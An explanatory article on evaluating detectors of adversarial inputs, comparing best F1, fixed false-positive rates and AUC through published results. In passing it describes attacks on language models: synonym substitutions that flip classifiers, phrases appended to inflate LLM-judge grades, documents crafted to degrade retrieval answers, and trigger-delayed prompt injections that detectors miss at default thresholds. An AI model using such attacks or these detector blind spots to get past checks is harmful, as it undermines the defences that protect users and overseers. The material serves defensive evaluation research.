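# Comparing Detectors of Adversarial Inputs: Best F1 Scores, Thresholds and Attack Budgets

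## What does an adversarial detector do, and what must a comparison hold fixed?

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. An adversarial detector is a separate check that runs alongside the model and flags inputs that are likely to be adversarial. Detectors are appealing partly because they leave the model unchanged. The main alternative, adversarial training, retrains the model on attacked inputs, which takes computing time and tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. Researchers have proposed many detectors for images and text, and often rank them by a single number, such as an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. That number depends on the test set-up as well as the detector.

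In the best-known image case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*) took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and shifted its pixel values by 0.007, each in the direction that increased the classifier's error. The photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Such small shifts can change the label because they all move the classifier's output in the same direction. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε can move the output by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of pixels even if no pixel changes by more than ε.

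Any change to a text is visible, since even the smallest replaces a character or a word, so many attacks on text use synonyms. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, give the example of a film-review snippet, "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further to judge sentiment, labels it positive with 99.9% confidence. The attack, PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), ranks the words by their influence on the prediction and replaces them with synonyms from a lexical database. Replacing "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous" changes the label to negative, with 56.3% confidence.

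### From a score to an alarm

Most detectors compute a detector score s(x) for an input x and flag it as adversarial if the score exceeds a threshold β. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) defines a detector this way. Moving the threshold affects only which inputs the detector flags, not their scores.

A higher score usually means an attack is more likely, but some papers reverse the scale. Colombo and colleagues' detector, for example, gives high scores to ordinary inputs and flags inputs with low scores. Negating such scores puts them on the usual scale and changes nothing else.

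### Six ways to compute the score

A perplexity detector scores a text by how improbable it is under a language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), so a text in which every token has a probability of 1 in 100 has a perplexity of 100. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) lists perplexities under GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, of 136.60 for "This film is good", 237.38 for "This film is bad" and 1,044.97 for "This film is goodd". In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues used a perplexity threshold to filter prompts to chatbots. Google's researchers included a similar filter in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), but warned that code, web addresses and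 mathematics can have high perplexity without any attack.

Frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), the method of Mozes and colleagues, relies on the tendency of synonym attacks to replace common words with rare ones. It replaces each rare word with a more common word of similar meaning and runs the classifier again. The score is the drop in the classifier's confidence in the label it first gave. In the romantic comedy example, FGWS happens to restore the original sentence exactly. The classifier returns to 99.9% positive and its confidence in "negative" drops from 56.3% to 0.1%, so the score is about 0.56.

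Other detectors use the model's internal representation of the input, a long list of numbers that the final layer turns into a label. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) computes the average representation μ of each class in the training data and a covariance matrix Σ that describes the spread around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input's representation f to the nearest class average, (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ). Because this distance is scaled by the spread, a deviation of 5 adds much more to the score along a direction where ordinary inputs vary by 1 than along one where they vary by 10.

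Density estimation is a closely related method that measures how densely ordinary examples surround the input's representation and gives a high detector score when the density is low. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) places a small bell curve on every training example of the predicted class and adds up their heights at the new input. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to text. It compresses the representation, sets aside outliers that would distort the fit, and then fits one Gaussian distribution per class. With a Gaussian, the log-density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so this detector differs from that of Lee and colleagues mainly in how it estimates the averages and the spread.

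Measuring model uncertainty requires several predictions for the same input, commonly made by using dropout to switch off a random part of the network on each run. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compare two scores based on these runs. Predictive entropy measures how spread out the averaged prediction is. Mutual information is that entropy minus the average entropy of the single runs, so it measures how much the runs disagree. If every run gives 50/50 between "1" and "7", the digit is probably ambiguous. The entropy is then 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. If half the runs give "1" with certainty and half give "7" with certainty, both scores are 1 bit. Smith and Gal favour mutual information because ambiguous inputs that are not adversarial do not raise it. They also point out that both scores are weak against attacks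 that make the model confidently wrong, because such attacks lower predictive entropy, which mutual information can never exceed.

The linear "residue" detector in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* (Raina and Gales, 2022) is a small trained classifier with 769 parameters. It multiplies the numbers in a sentence's internal representation by learned weights, adds a constant and converts the sum into a probability of attack. The idea is that a word-level attack has to change the representation along the few directions that decide the label, and that this leaves a residue in other directions, where ordinary text shows little. Unlike a perplexity score, the detector needs attacked examples to learn its weights.

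### Counting catches and false alarms

Every test input is either clean or attacked, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass, so four counts describe the outcome at any one threshold. In one experiment by Mozes and colleagues, on IMDb film reviews under the PWWS attack, FGWS flagged 76.4% of the attacked reviews and 9.3% of the clean ones. The middle row of the table rounds these rates to whole counts for a test with 100 inputs of each kind. The other two rows are invented to show how the counts might change if the same scores were used with a stricter or looser threshold.

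| Threshold | Attacked, flagged (true positives) | Attacked, missed (false negatives) | Clean, flagged (false positives) | Clean, passed (true negatives) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 50 | 2 | 98 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Middle | 76 | 24 | 9 | 91 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Loose | 90 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, 76/100 = 0.76 in the middle row. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, 9/100 = 0.09. Together, the two rates are the operating point of that threshold. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacked, 76/(76 + 9) = 0.89.

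F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It also equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives. For the middle row, this gives 152/(152 + 9 + 24) = 0.82, in line with the 82.3% that Mozes and colleagues report. A detector's best F1 is the highest F1 that any threshold reaches on the test data. Among these three rows, the middle one has the highest F1, by a small margin (0.822 against 0.818).

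Moving the threshold from strict to loose traces out a curve. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the three rows give the points (0.50, 0.96), (0.76, 0.89) and (0.90, 0.75), with recall first. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It runs from (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, through (0.02, 0.50), (0.09, 0.76) and (0.30, 0.90) to (1, 1), where it flags everything.

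AUC is the area under the ROC curve. Joining those five points with straight lines gives strips of 0.005, 0.044, 0.174 and 0.665, which add up to 0.89. AUC is also the chance that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. The table's three thresholds divide the scores into four bands. From highest to lowest, the bands hold 50, 26, 14 and 10 attacked inputs and 2, 7, 21 and 70 clean ones. The attacked input is in the higher band in 8,246 of the 10,000 possible pairs of one attacked and one clean input, and both inputs are in the same band in another 1,276. Counting half of the pairs that share a band gives 8,884 out of 10,000, or 0.89, which matches the area.

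A detector whose scores carry no information has an AUC of 0.5, and a lower value means that attacked inputs tend to score below clean ones. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports results for a perplexity detector on documents written to degrade the answers of a language model that retrieves them. Its AUC was 0.548 on Natural Questions, a set of general questions, 0.760 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, and 0.197 on FiQA, a collection of financial texts. The attacked financial documents were more fluent than the genuine ones, with a mean perplexity of 11.4 against 20.1. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUC from 0.197 to 0.803, but the detector would then flag the most fluent genuine documents, and a defender would have to know beforehand that the score needed reversing.

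Papers sometimes use these names differently. Lee and colleagues count clean inputs as the positives, and report a "true negative rate" of 95.8% at a true-positive rate of 95% for one attack on small colour photographs. This means their detector flags 95.8% of the attacked images and 5% of the clean ones. Yoo and colleagues word their definition of the true-positive rate as the share of flagged inputs that are attacked, which is precision.

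### Attack budgets and the fooling rate

An attack budget limits how much an attack may change an input. For text, the simplest budget is a number of edits, N. In a substitution attack, N is the number of words the attacker may replace. In a concatenation attack, it is the number of words the attacker adds at the end, often the same words for every input. For instance, in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) append phrases of two or four words to texts to raise the grades a language model gives them.

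The same N covers a larger share of a short text than of a long one. Raina and Gales use 25 substitutions for IMDb reviews and 40 for AG News, a collection of news items. Yoo and colleagues give median lengths of 161 and 44 for texts from these two sources, so the budgets cover about 16% of a typical review and about 91% of a typical news item, if enough words have synonyms. Some text attacks have no fixed N and instead require the altered sentence to stay similar to the original. TextFooler, which Yoo and colleagues test, requires a cosine similarity above 0.5 between numerical representations of the two sentences.

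For images, the budget is usually a number epsilon (ε) together with a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of the whole change. Under the maximum norm, written L∞, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 "norm" is the number of values changed. Shifting 100 pixel values by 0.1 each gives an L∞ size of 0.1, an L2 size of 1 and an L0 size of 100, while shifting a single value by 1 gives a size of 1 on all three measures. Readers therefore need both the norm and the pixel scale to interpret an epsilon. Goodfellow and colleagues use 0.25 for handwritten digits on a scale from 0 to 1. Raina and Gales use 12 and 48 for photographs on a scale from 0 to 255, which is equivalent to about 0.05 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1.

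Some image attacks search for the smallest change that fools the model, rather than working within a fixed limit. Feinman and colleagues include one, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which jointly minimises the size of the change and the model's score for the correct label relative to the others. The size of the change therefore differs between images, and a setting for how confidently wrong the model must be partly replaces epsilon.

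A larger epsilon makes an error more likely and the alteration easier for a person to spot, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). The fooling rate measures how often an attack causes errors, as a share of the inputs the model had classified correctly. Raina and Gales report a fooling rate of 0.70 for 25 substitutions on IMDb and 0.77 for 6 substitutions on a set of Twitter messages. Other papers give the model's accuracy after the attack, which can be converted into a fooling rate using the accuracy before it. In the tests by Mozes and colleagues, PWWS lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb from about 93.4% to 41.0%. The attack turned 52.4 of every 93.4 correct answers into errors, a fooling rate of about 0.56.

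### The threshold, the test mix and the budget

Anyone comparing two detectors has to settle three things. The first is the threshold at which to count alarms, unless the comparison uses a summary such as AUC that covers all thresholds. The second is the mix of test inputs: what share are attacked, whether the clean originals of the attacked inputs are also included, and whether attacks that failed to change the label are kept. The third is the attack and its budget.

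Published figures depend on all three choices. Raina and Gales, for example, report an F1 of 0.91 for their residue detector on IMDb. They used the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test data, a test set of original and attacked reviews, and an attack budget of 25 substituted words.

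## How do detection papers choose the threshold?

Most detection papers handle the threshold in one of four ways. Some set it so that the detector flags a fixed share of clean inputs, often 10%. Some pick the value that gives the highest F1 on the test data, and others keep a default such as 0.5. The rest report AUC, which covers every threshold. Which of two detectors ranks higher can depend on this choice, even with the same test inputs.

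### Four conventions

Mozes and colleagues choose the threshold for FGWS, their rare-word detector, so that it flags at most 10% of the unaltered texts in a separate validation set. On the test data, the false-positive rate stayed just under that limit for IMDb reviews but reached 11.4% for SST-2, a collection of short excerpts from film reviews. Choosing the threshold this way requires only unaltered text, so a defender can do it before seeing any attack. However, Mozes and colleagues did use attacked examples to tune a second setting, the frequency below which a word counts as rare.

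Yoo and colleagues also allow 10% false positives. They add that the right rate depends on how much safety matters in the application, and that the field should adopt a stricter standard as detectors improve. They report the true-positive rate (TPR) and F1 at this setting, but F1 adds little to the TPR. With equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs and a false-positive rate of 0.10, F1 equals 2 × TPR / (TPR + 1.10), so a detector that catches more attacks also gets a higher F1. For example, a TPR of 0.966 gives an F1 of 0.935, which matches one of their results.

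Raina and Gales use best F1 to rank five detectors. On IMDb, the residue detector scores 0.91, ahead of FGWS at 0.87. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, a detector based on model uncertainty leads with 0.90, and the residue detector scores 0.80. In a later paper, *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Raina and Gales describe the threshold with the highest F1 as the typical operating point. The detector in that paper predicts which texts are easy to attack, rather than which have been attacked, but the calculation is the same.

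The default threshold of 0.5 suits detectors that output a probability, since they then flag any input they rate as more likely than not to be an attack. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) uses this threshold to measure the accuracy of commercial services that recognise AI-generated images. In its tests, the attacker alters images to make these services mistake real images for generated ones or the reverse.

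For the other detectors under attack, Eddoubi and colleagues report AUC and its percentage drop from the clean images. They leave out accuracy and F1 because both depend on a threshold that nobody had calibrated for their data. On the clean images, for example, one detector had an F1 of 0.81 and an AUC of 0.73, while another had an F1 of 0.55 and an AUC of 0.84. The second detector was better at ranking generated images above real ones, but its threshold was poorly suited to these images.

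A paper can also compare detectors at different operating points without stating a rule for choosing them. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, train a classifier on how a model's output changes when they hide each word of a text in turn. In an attacked text, hiding a substituted word often restores the original label. They compare this detector with FGWS on F1 and on the share of attacks caught. On short Rotten Tomatoes reviews under the PWWS synonym attack, their detector caught 85.1% of the attacks and FGWS 67.8%, but FGWS had the higher F1, 78.9% against 74.1%. Their detector must therefore have flagged more clean texts, but these figures alone don't show whether it is a worse detector or just has a looser threshold.

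### Thirty comparisons and two rankings

Yoo and colleagues report results both at a fixed operating point and as AUC, which makes their paper the clearest case of a ranking that depends on the measure. They tested 30 of the 32 combinations of four text collections, four attacks and two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They dropped the other two because the strictest attack, a version of TextFooler with tighter limits on changes in meaning, produced too few successful examples on SST-2. They compared their density detector with FGWS, with perplexity under GPT-2, and with a simpler Gaussian method based on work by Lee and colleagues.

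The density detector had the highest AUC in 29 of the 30 combinations, but it led on all three measures in only 25. In the other five, FGWS had the higher true-positive rate and F1. All five involved the PWWS attack:

| Texts and model | TPR, density | TPR, FGWS | F1, density | F1, FGWS | AUC, density | AUC, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, BERT | 87.8% | 88.2% | 0.888 | 0.890 | 0.952 | 0.908 |
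| AG News, BERT | 88.7% | 91.0% | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.908 |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 84.5% | 86.6% | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.939 | 0.879 |
| SST-2, BERT | 54.3% | 79.9% | 0.661 | 0.849 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 67.7% | 80.8% | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.891 | 0.864 |

In four of these five cases, the density detector still has the higher AUC. In the fifth, SST-2 with BERT, the two AUCs differ by 0.001, less than the standard error of either, yet FGWS catches about 80% of the attacks and the density detector catches 54%.

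Two ROC curves can produce such results if they cross. In the last row, FGWS has the higher curve at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 10%, but the density detector has more area under its curve, so it must be ahead at some other rate. To estimate where, we can imagine a detector with only one useful threshold. Its ROC curve would be two straight lines, from (0, 0) to that operating point and from there to (1, 1), with area (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2 under them. For FGWS this gives (1 + 0.808 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.854, close to its reported AUC of 0.864. For the density detector it gives 0.789, well below the reported 0.891.

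FGWS therefore gains little from a looser threshold, probably because it gives a score of zero to every text in which it finds no rare word to replace, and so cannot rank those texts against each other. The density detector gives graded scores throughout and probably gets its higher AUC from false-positive rates above 10%. A defender who can accept false alarms on 10% of clean texts and expects PWWS attacks on short reviews would do better with FGWS. AUC ranks the density detector higher because it weights all false-positive rates equally, including rates above 50% that few defenders would accept.

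### The case for best F1

The main argument for best F1 is that it separates the quality of a detector's scores from the placement of its threshold. Halving every score would not change the order of the inputs, so the best F1 and the AUC would stay the same. But at a default threshold of 0.5, the detector would no longer flag anything and would appear to fail completely, although halving the threshold would fix it.

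In *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues (2022) recommend best F1. They argue that a comparison is fair only if each model has its own optimal threshold. Anomaly detection looks for unusual records, such as fraudulent payments or network intrusions. It is a broader problem than adversarial detection, but it also relies on scores and thresholds. Alvarez and colleagues re-tested twelve methods on five datasets after finding that earlier papers had compared results obtained with different threshold rules.

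The main alternative they discuss is a percentile rule. If 20% of the test inputs are anomalous, the rule flags the 20% with the highest scores. Because the number of flagged inputs equals the number of anomalies, there are as many false alarms as missed anomalies, and precision, recall and F1 are all equal. According to Alvarez and colleagues, the threshold with the best F1 usually lies near the one this rule sets. Using the rule requires knowing how many inputs are anomalous, though not which ones, and a defender rarely knows that number.

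*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a default threshold can misrepresent a detector. The paper studies prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document or email so that an AI agent will read and obey them. The ones it studies wait for a trigger, such as the user typing "thanks". The paper tests three publicly released detectors that had not been trained on this kind of attack. Prompt Guard 2, made by Meta, had the highest AUC, 0.954, but at its default threshold of 0.5 it flagged only 16.5% of the attacks, and ranking all three detectors at 0.5 would have put it last. When each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of the harmless documents, Prompt Guard 2 came first, catching 52.7% of the attacks, ahead of PIGuard with 40.5% and PIShield with 13.4%.

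Szczepaniak and colleagues found a similar effect in their detector, DeFuse. It moves a window of 15 words through a document in steps of five words, scores each window, and takes the highest score as the document's score. They tested it on documents of seven lengths, with 500 harmless and 500 attacked documents at each length. The table shows four of the seven lengths, with the number of windows in a harmless document at each.

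| Words | Windows | AUC | FPR at 0.5 | F1 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1.000 | 6.4% | 0.969 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.9999 | 30.6% | 0.867 |
| 500 | 98 | 0.9996 | 85.6% | 0.700 |
| 2,000 | 398 | 0.998 | 100% | 0.667 |

The detector's F1 score is low on long documents, although its AUC is close to 1 at every length. This happens because each document is given the score of its highest-scoring window. If each harmless window has a probability p of exceeding the threshold, and the windows are independent, a harmless document with N windows has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^N of raising a false alarm. With p = 0.01, that probability is 2% for two windows and 98% for 398, even though the detector is equally accurate on each window.

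Reporting the best F1 would have avoided this problem. At 2,000 words, a higher threshold catches 96.8% of the attacked documents without flagging any harmless ones. The F1 there is 2 × 0.968 / 1.968 = 0.984, so the best F1 must be at least that high. At 20 words, the same calculation gives at least 0.999. The fall from 0.969 to 0.667 at the default threshold is therefore almost entirely due to the threshold's position. Szczepaniak and colleagues likewise conclude that F1 at a fixed threshold "measures threshold placement, not detection quality".

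### The case against best F1

The main objection to choosing the threshold with the best F1 is that it requires knowing which inputs are attacked. A defender doesn't know this and uses the detector to find out. The defender has to choose a threshold beforehand, and the F1 they get depends on how close it is to the best one.

The DeFuse results also support this objection. The detector's best F1 on long documents is at least 0.984, but a user who left the threshold at 0.5 would see it flag every long document. Researchers can easily correct poor calibration because they have the labels, but a deployed detector runs with a threshold already set. DeFuse's threshold also has to vary with document length. To keep false alarms at 5% of harmless documents, the permitted rate per window is 1 − 0.95^(1/N) for a document with N windows, which is about 2.5% for two windows and 0.013% for 398.

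Szczepaniak and colleagues report AUC together with the true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate, and name the clean documents they used to set the threshold. If they need a single number, they prefer the true-positive rate at 5% false positives. This measure still avoids the arbitrary default threshold of 0.5, and a defender can set the threshold the same way using only clean documents. The threshold may not transfer perfectly. Mozes and colleagues targeted a false-positive rate of 10% on SST-2 and got 11.4%, but a paper can measure and report this error.

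Best F1 also allows each detector a different false-positive rate, so two detectors with the same best F1 may differ greatly in usefulness. In the tests by Alvarez and colleagues on a large set of simulated network attacks, a neural network method called DROCC had an F1 of 45.6% and an older method, the one-class support vector machine, had 45.4%. DROCC found 99.6% of the attacks, but only 29.6% of its alarms were correct. The older method found only 30.6% of the attacks, but 92.5% of its alarms were correct. An analyst with time to check only a few alarms a day would want the older method, but could not tell this from the F1 scores. Alvarez and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report precision and recall alongside F1.

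However, they consider threshold-free measures more informative than a guessed threshold when the share of anomalies is unknown, as it usually is in practice. They favour the area under the precision-recall curve over AUC because it is more sensitive to errors on the rare class. On the same network data, a simple autoencoder, which flags inputs it cannot reconstruct well, scored 0.882 on AUC but 0.689 on the area under the precision-recall curve.

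Best F1 is a reasonable way to measure whether a detector's scores could separate attacked from clean inputs, and it is fairer than using a default threshold of 0.5 for every detector. It is much weaker evidence about which detector to install. Comparing detectors at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to the decision a defender faces, provided the threshold is set on separate clean data and does not change during the test.

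### When a fixed rate jumps

A fixed false-positive rate can also be misleading, particularly when many inputs share the same score. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) gives an example from outside adversarial machine learning. Reviewers at large computer science conferences bid for the papers they want to review, and some agree to bid on each other's papers and then give them inflated scores. Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 9,000 reviewers, 5% of them colluding, and tested several ways of finding the colluders.

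One of Xing and Brian's detectors counts the cases in which two reviewers have bid on each other's papers. They tested four types of detector on the simplest colluders, who made no effort to hide their bids. The best F1 was 0.156 with an allowed false-positive rate of 5%, and 0.567 with 10%. The colluders' behaviour and the detector scores were the same in both tests.

The jump occurs because only 6.8% of honest reviewers score above zero on the mutual-bid detector. Xing and Brian set the threshold at the score that the permitted share of honest reviewers would exceed, and flag only reviewers who score strictly above it. With 5% permitted, the threshold falls among the scores of honest reviewers who have at least one mutual bid, so the detector misses a colluder with a single mutual bid, the typical sign of a simple deal. With 10% permitted, which is more than the 6.8% who score above zero,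 the threshold drops to zero and the detector flags everyone with a mutual bid.

The nominal false-positive rates also differ from the real ones. At the 5% setting, the detector had a precision of 36.2% and a recall of 10.0%. With about 450 colluders, that means it caught about 45 of them and flagged about 79 of the 8,550 honest reviewers, a false-positive rate of 0.9%. At the 10% setting, it flagged the 6.8% of honest reviewers who had a mutual bid, or about 580 people. Its F1 of 0.567 implies that it caught roughly 410 colluders, or about nine in ten. No setting gave a false-positive rate between 0.9% and 6.8%.

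The results at other settings fit this explanation. F1 was also 0.156 at a permitted rate of 2%, and it stayed at 0.567 when the rate rose to 20%. The setting also changed which colluders looked easier to catch. At 5%, F1 was higher for colluders who hid their deals among extra bids (0.322) than for those who did not (0.156), because the extra bids created more mutual pairs by chance. At 10%, it was slightly lower for those who hid their deals (0.551) than for those who did not (0.567). Against colluders who combined several methods of evasion, F1 rose only from 0.216 to 0.228, so a more generous threshold would not have helped much.

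Tied scores at the top of the scale cause the same problem. Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained DeFuse and ran it on the material an AI agent reads while working. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%, but couldn't reach it because 4.5% of the harmless items scored 0.9999 or more and the scores were too tightly packed. Their rule fell back to a threshold that flagged 0.10% of harmless items. At that threshold, 25.8% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 34.3% without any defence. At a false-positive rate of 5%, which the detector could reach, only 3.0% succeeded. A paper that reports results at a fixed false-positive rate should therefore give both the target and the rate the detector reached, and preferably results at several rates.

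## What does a best F1 score say about false alarms?

A best F1 score does not determine the false-positive rate. In the network-attack tests, the two methods with nearly equal F1 scores had different false-positive rates. Rewriting F1 in terms of the true-positive and false-positive rates shows how large such differences can be. It also shows that a detector that flags every input scores 0.667 if half of the test inputs are attacked.

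### F1 in terms of the two rates

Let p be the attacked share, the fraction of the test set that consists of attacked inputs. Let R be the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate. As fractions of the whole test set, the true positives are pR, the false negatives are p(1 − R) and the false positives are (1 − p)F. Putting these fractions in place of the counts in F1 gives

F1 = 2pR / (2pR + (1 − p)F + p(1 − R)) = 2pR / (pR + (1 − p)F + p)

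When the data has equal numbers of attacked and clean inputs, p is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to 2R / (R + F + 1). *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) lists this expression as a version of F1 that does not depend on the mix of classes.

On balanced data, F1 falls only slightly as false alarms increase. For a detector that catches 90% of the attacks, the short formula gives an F1 of 0.942 if the detector flags 1% of clean inputs and 0.900 if it flags 10%.

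### The score for flagging everything

If the threshold is below every score, the detector flags every input. The detection rate and the false alarm rate are then both 1, and F1 is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the fraction of inputs that are attacked. F1 is therefore 0.667 when half the inputs are attacked, 0.18 when one in ten is, and 0.02 when one in a hundred is. Every detector has such a threshold, so its best F1 is at least this high. On balanced data, best F1 therefore ranges from 0.667 to 1.

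A detector with no information cannot beat the floor either, except by luck. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove this for a classifier that gives every input the same score and so can only flag inputs at random. Suppose a test has 100 attacked and 100 clean inputs. Flagging 20 at random catches 10 attacks on average, for an F1 of 20/120 = 0.17. Flagging 100 gives 100/200 = 0.50, and flagging all 200 gives 200/300 = 0.67. Such a detector's expected F1 rises as it flags more inputs, whatever share of the inputs is attacked.

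Lipton and colleagues consider this behaviour undesirable when the class of interest is rare, as it usually is. They studied software that tags biomedical articles with 26,853 subject labels. If the software loses the information that predicts a rare label, choosing thresholds to maximise the average of the labels' F1 scores makes it apply that label often.

Raina and Gales tested their perplexity detector on the original test texts plus a roughly equal number of attacked versions. With that mix, flagging every text gives an F1 of about 0.67, which is the floor for a best F1 score. The detector's best F1 was 0.68 on IMDb, 0.67 on Twitter messages, 0.69 on AG News, 0.67 on DBpedia and 0.68 on transcripts of a spoken English exam. Measured from the floor, it did hardly better than no detection at all. On IMDb, its 0.68 is only 4% of the way from the floor to a perfect score, while the residue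 detector's 0.91 is 73% of the way.

That does not prove that perplexity was useless against these attacks. A detector that caught half of the attacks with no false alarms would also have an F1 of 0.667 on balanced data, and many defenders would find it useful. Solving the short formula for R shows that a detector with a best F1 of 0.68 could catch up to 54% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, but it could also catch only 5%, no better than random flagging. Distinguishing these cases requires the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which best F1 does not provide.

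### Why the best threshold is half the best F1

Lipton and colleagues also show that if a detector's scores are calibrated probabilities, the threshold that gives the best F1 is exactly half the best F1. Calibrated means, for example, that 70% of the inputs with a score of 0.7 are attacked.

Suppose, for example, that a test has 100 attacked inputs, and a detector has so far flagged 110 inputs and caught 84 attacks. F1 is twice the number of attacks caught divided by the sum of attacked and flagged inputs, or 168/210 = 0.80. Flagging one more input, which has a probability s of being an attack, adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 on average if 2s is greater than 0.80, which means s is above 0.40. Lowering the threshold therefore keeps improving F1 until the next input's probability falls to half the F1 reached so far.

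For calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best F1, so it is never above 0.5 and is lower for weaker detectors. The threshold is 0.475 when the best F1 is 0.95, but only 0.35 when the best F1 is 0.70, so the weaker detector flags some inputs that are almost twice as likely to be clean as attacked. An uninformative detector on balanced data gives every input a probability of 0.5. Its best F1 is 0.667, so the threshold is 0.333 and the detector flags everything.

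A more general version of the result covers scores that are not probabilities, such as perplexities and Mahalanobis distances. Flagging the inputs with a given score improves F1 if they include at least F1 / (2 − F1) attacked inputs for each clean one. For a best F1 of 0.80, this means at least two attacked inputs for every three clean ones, or a probability of at least 0.40 that an input with that score is attacked.

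Whether a detector should flag an input therefore depends on the other inputs in the test. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an input with a probability of 0.1. At the best threshold, the detector flags this input if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other input has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the detector does not flag it. A defender who must decide on each message as it arrives cannot apply such a rule, because the rest of the batch has not arrived yet.

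### Equal scores with unequal false alarms

On balanced data, the short formula gives the full range of operating points that could produce any given best F1. The table shows the two ends of that range, where the detector either raises no false alarms but misses some attacks, or catches every attack but flags some clean inputs.

| Best F1 | Attacks caught, if no false alarms | Clean inputs flagged, if every attack is caught |
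|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 54% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 82% | 22% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 11% |
| 0.98 | 96% | 4% |

A best F1 of 0.98 limits false alarms, at least on clean inputs like those in the test. But a detector with a best F1 of 0.80, which would seem decent in many papers, could flag half of all clean inputs.

Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, construct three classifiers with the same F1 of 0.769 on a test of 300 positive and 700 negative cases. The first finds 195 of the positives and raises 12 false alarms, the second finds 250 and raises 100, and the third finds 280 and raises 148. Their false-positive rates are 1.7%, 14.3% and 21.1%.

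These counts lie on a straight line, where each additional catch offsets 1.6 additional false alarms. This ratio is 2 / F1 − 1, so it rises as F1 falls. One catch offsets 1.1 false alarms at an F1 of 0.95, 1.9 at 0.70 and 3 at 0.50.

A result in Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, gives the same rate. They prove that maximising F1 amounts to minimising a weighted total of errors, where a missed positive has weight 1 − F*/2, a false alarm has weight F*/2, and F* is the highest F1 that the available classifiers can reach. If F* is 0.769, a miss has weight 0.615 and a false alarm 0.385, and the ratio is again 1.6. Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 therefore puts less weight on false alarms for a weak detector than for a strong one. A mail provider or a bank would base the weights on the harm done to it by a blocked message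 or a missed attack, and would use the same weights for every detector it considered.

Hand and Christen (2017), in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms*, make a similar objection in a different field. Record linkage is the task of finding entries in one or more databases that refer to the same person or thing. They show that F1, normally defined as a harmonic mean, can also be written as an ordinary weighted average of recall and precision:

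F1 = w × recall + (1 − w) × precision, where w = precision / (precision + recall)

For a detector, the weight w on recall equals the number of attacked inputs divided by the sum of attacked and flagged inputs. A detector that flags more inputs therefore gets a lower weight on recall and a higher weight on precision. For the three classifiers with an F1 of 0.769, ordered from fewest flagged inputs to most, the weight on recall is 0.592, 0.462 and 0.412. Hand and Christen argue that the relative importance of precision and recall should depend on the problem and the user, not on the method being evaluated. They call F1's dependence on the method a major conceptual weakness.

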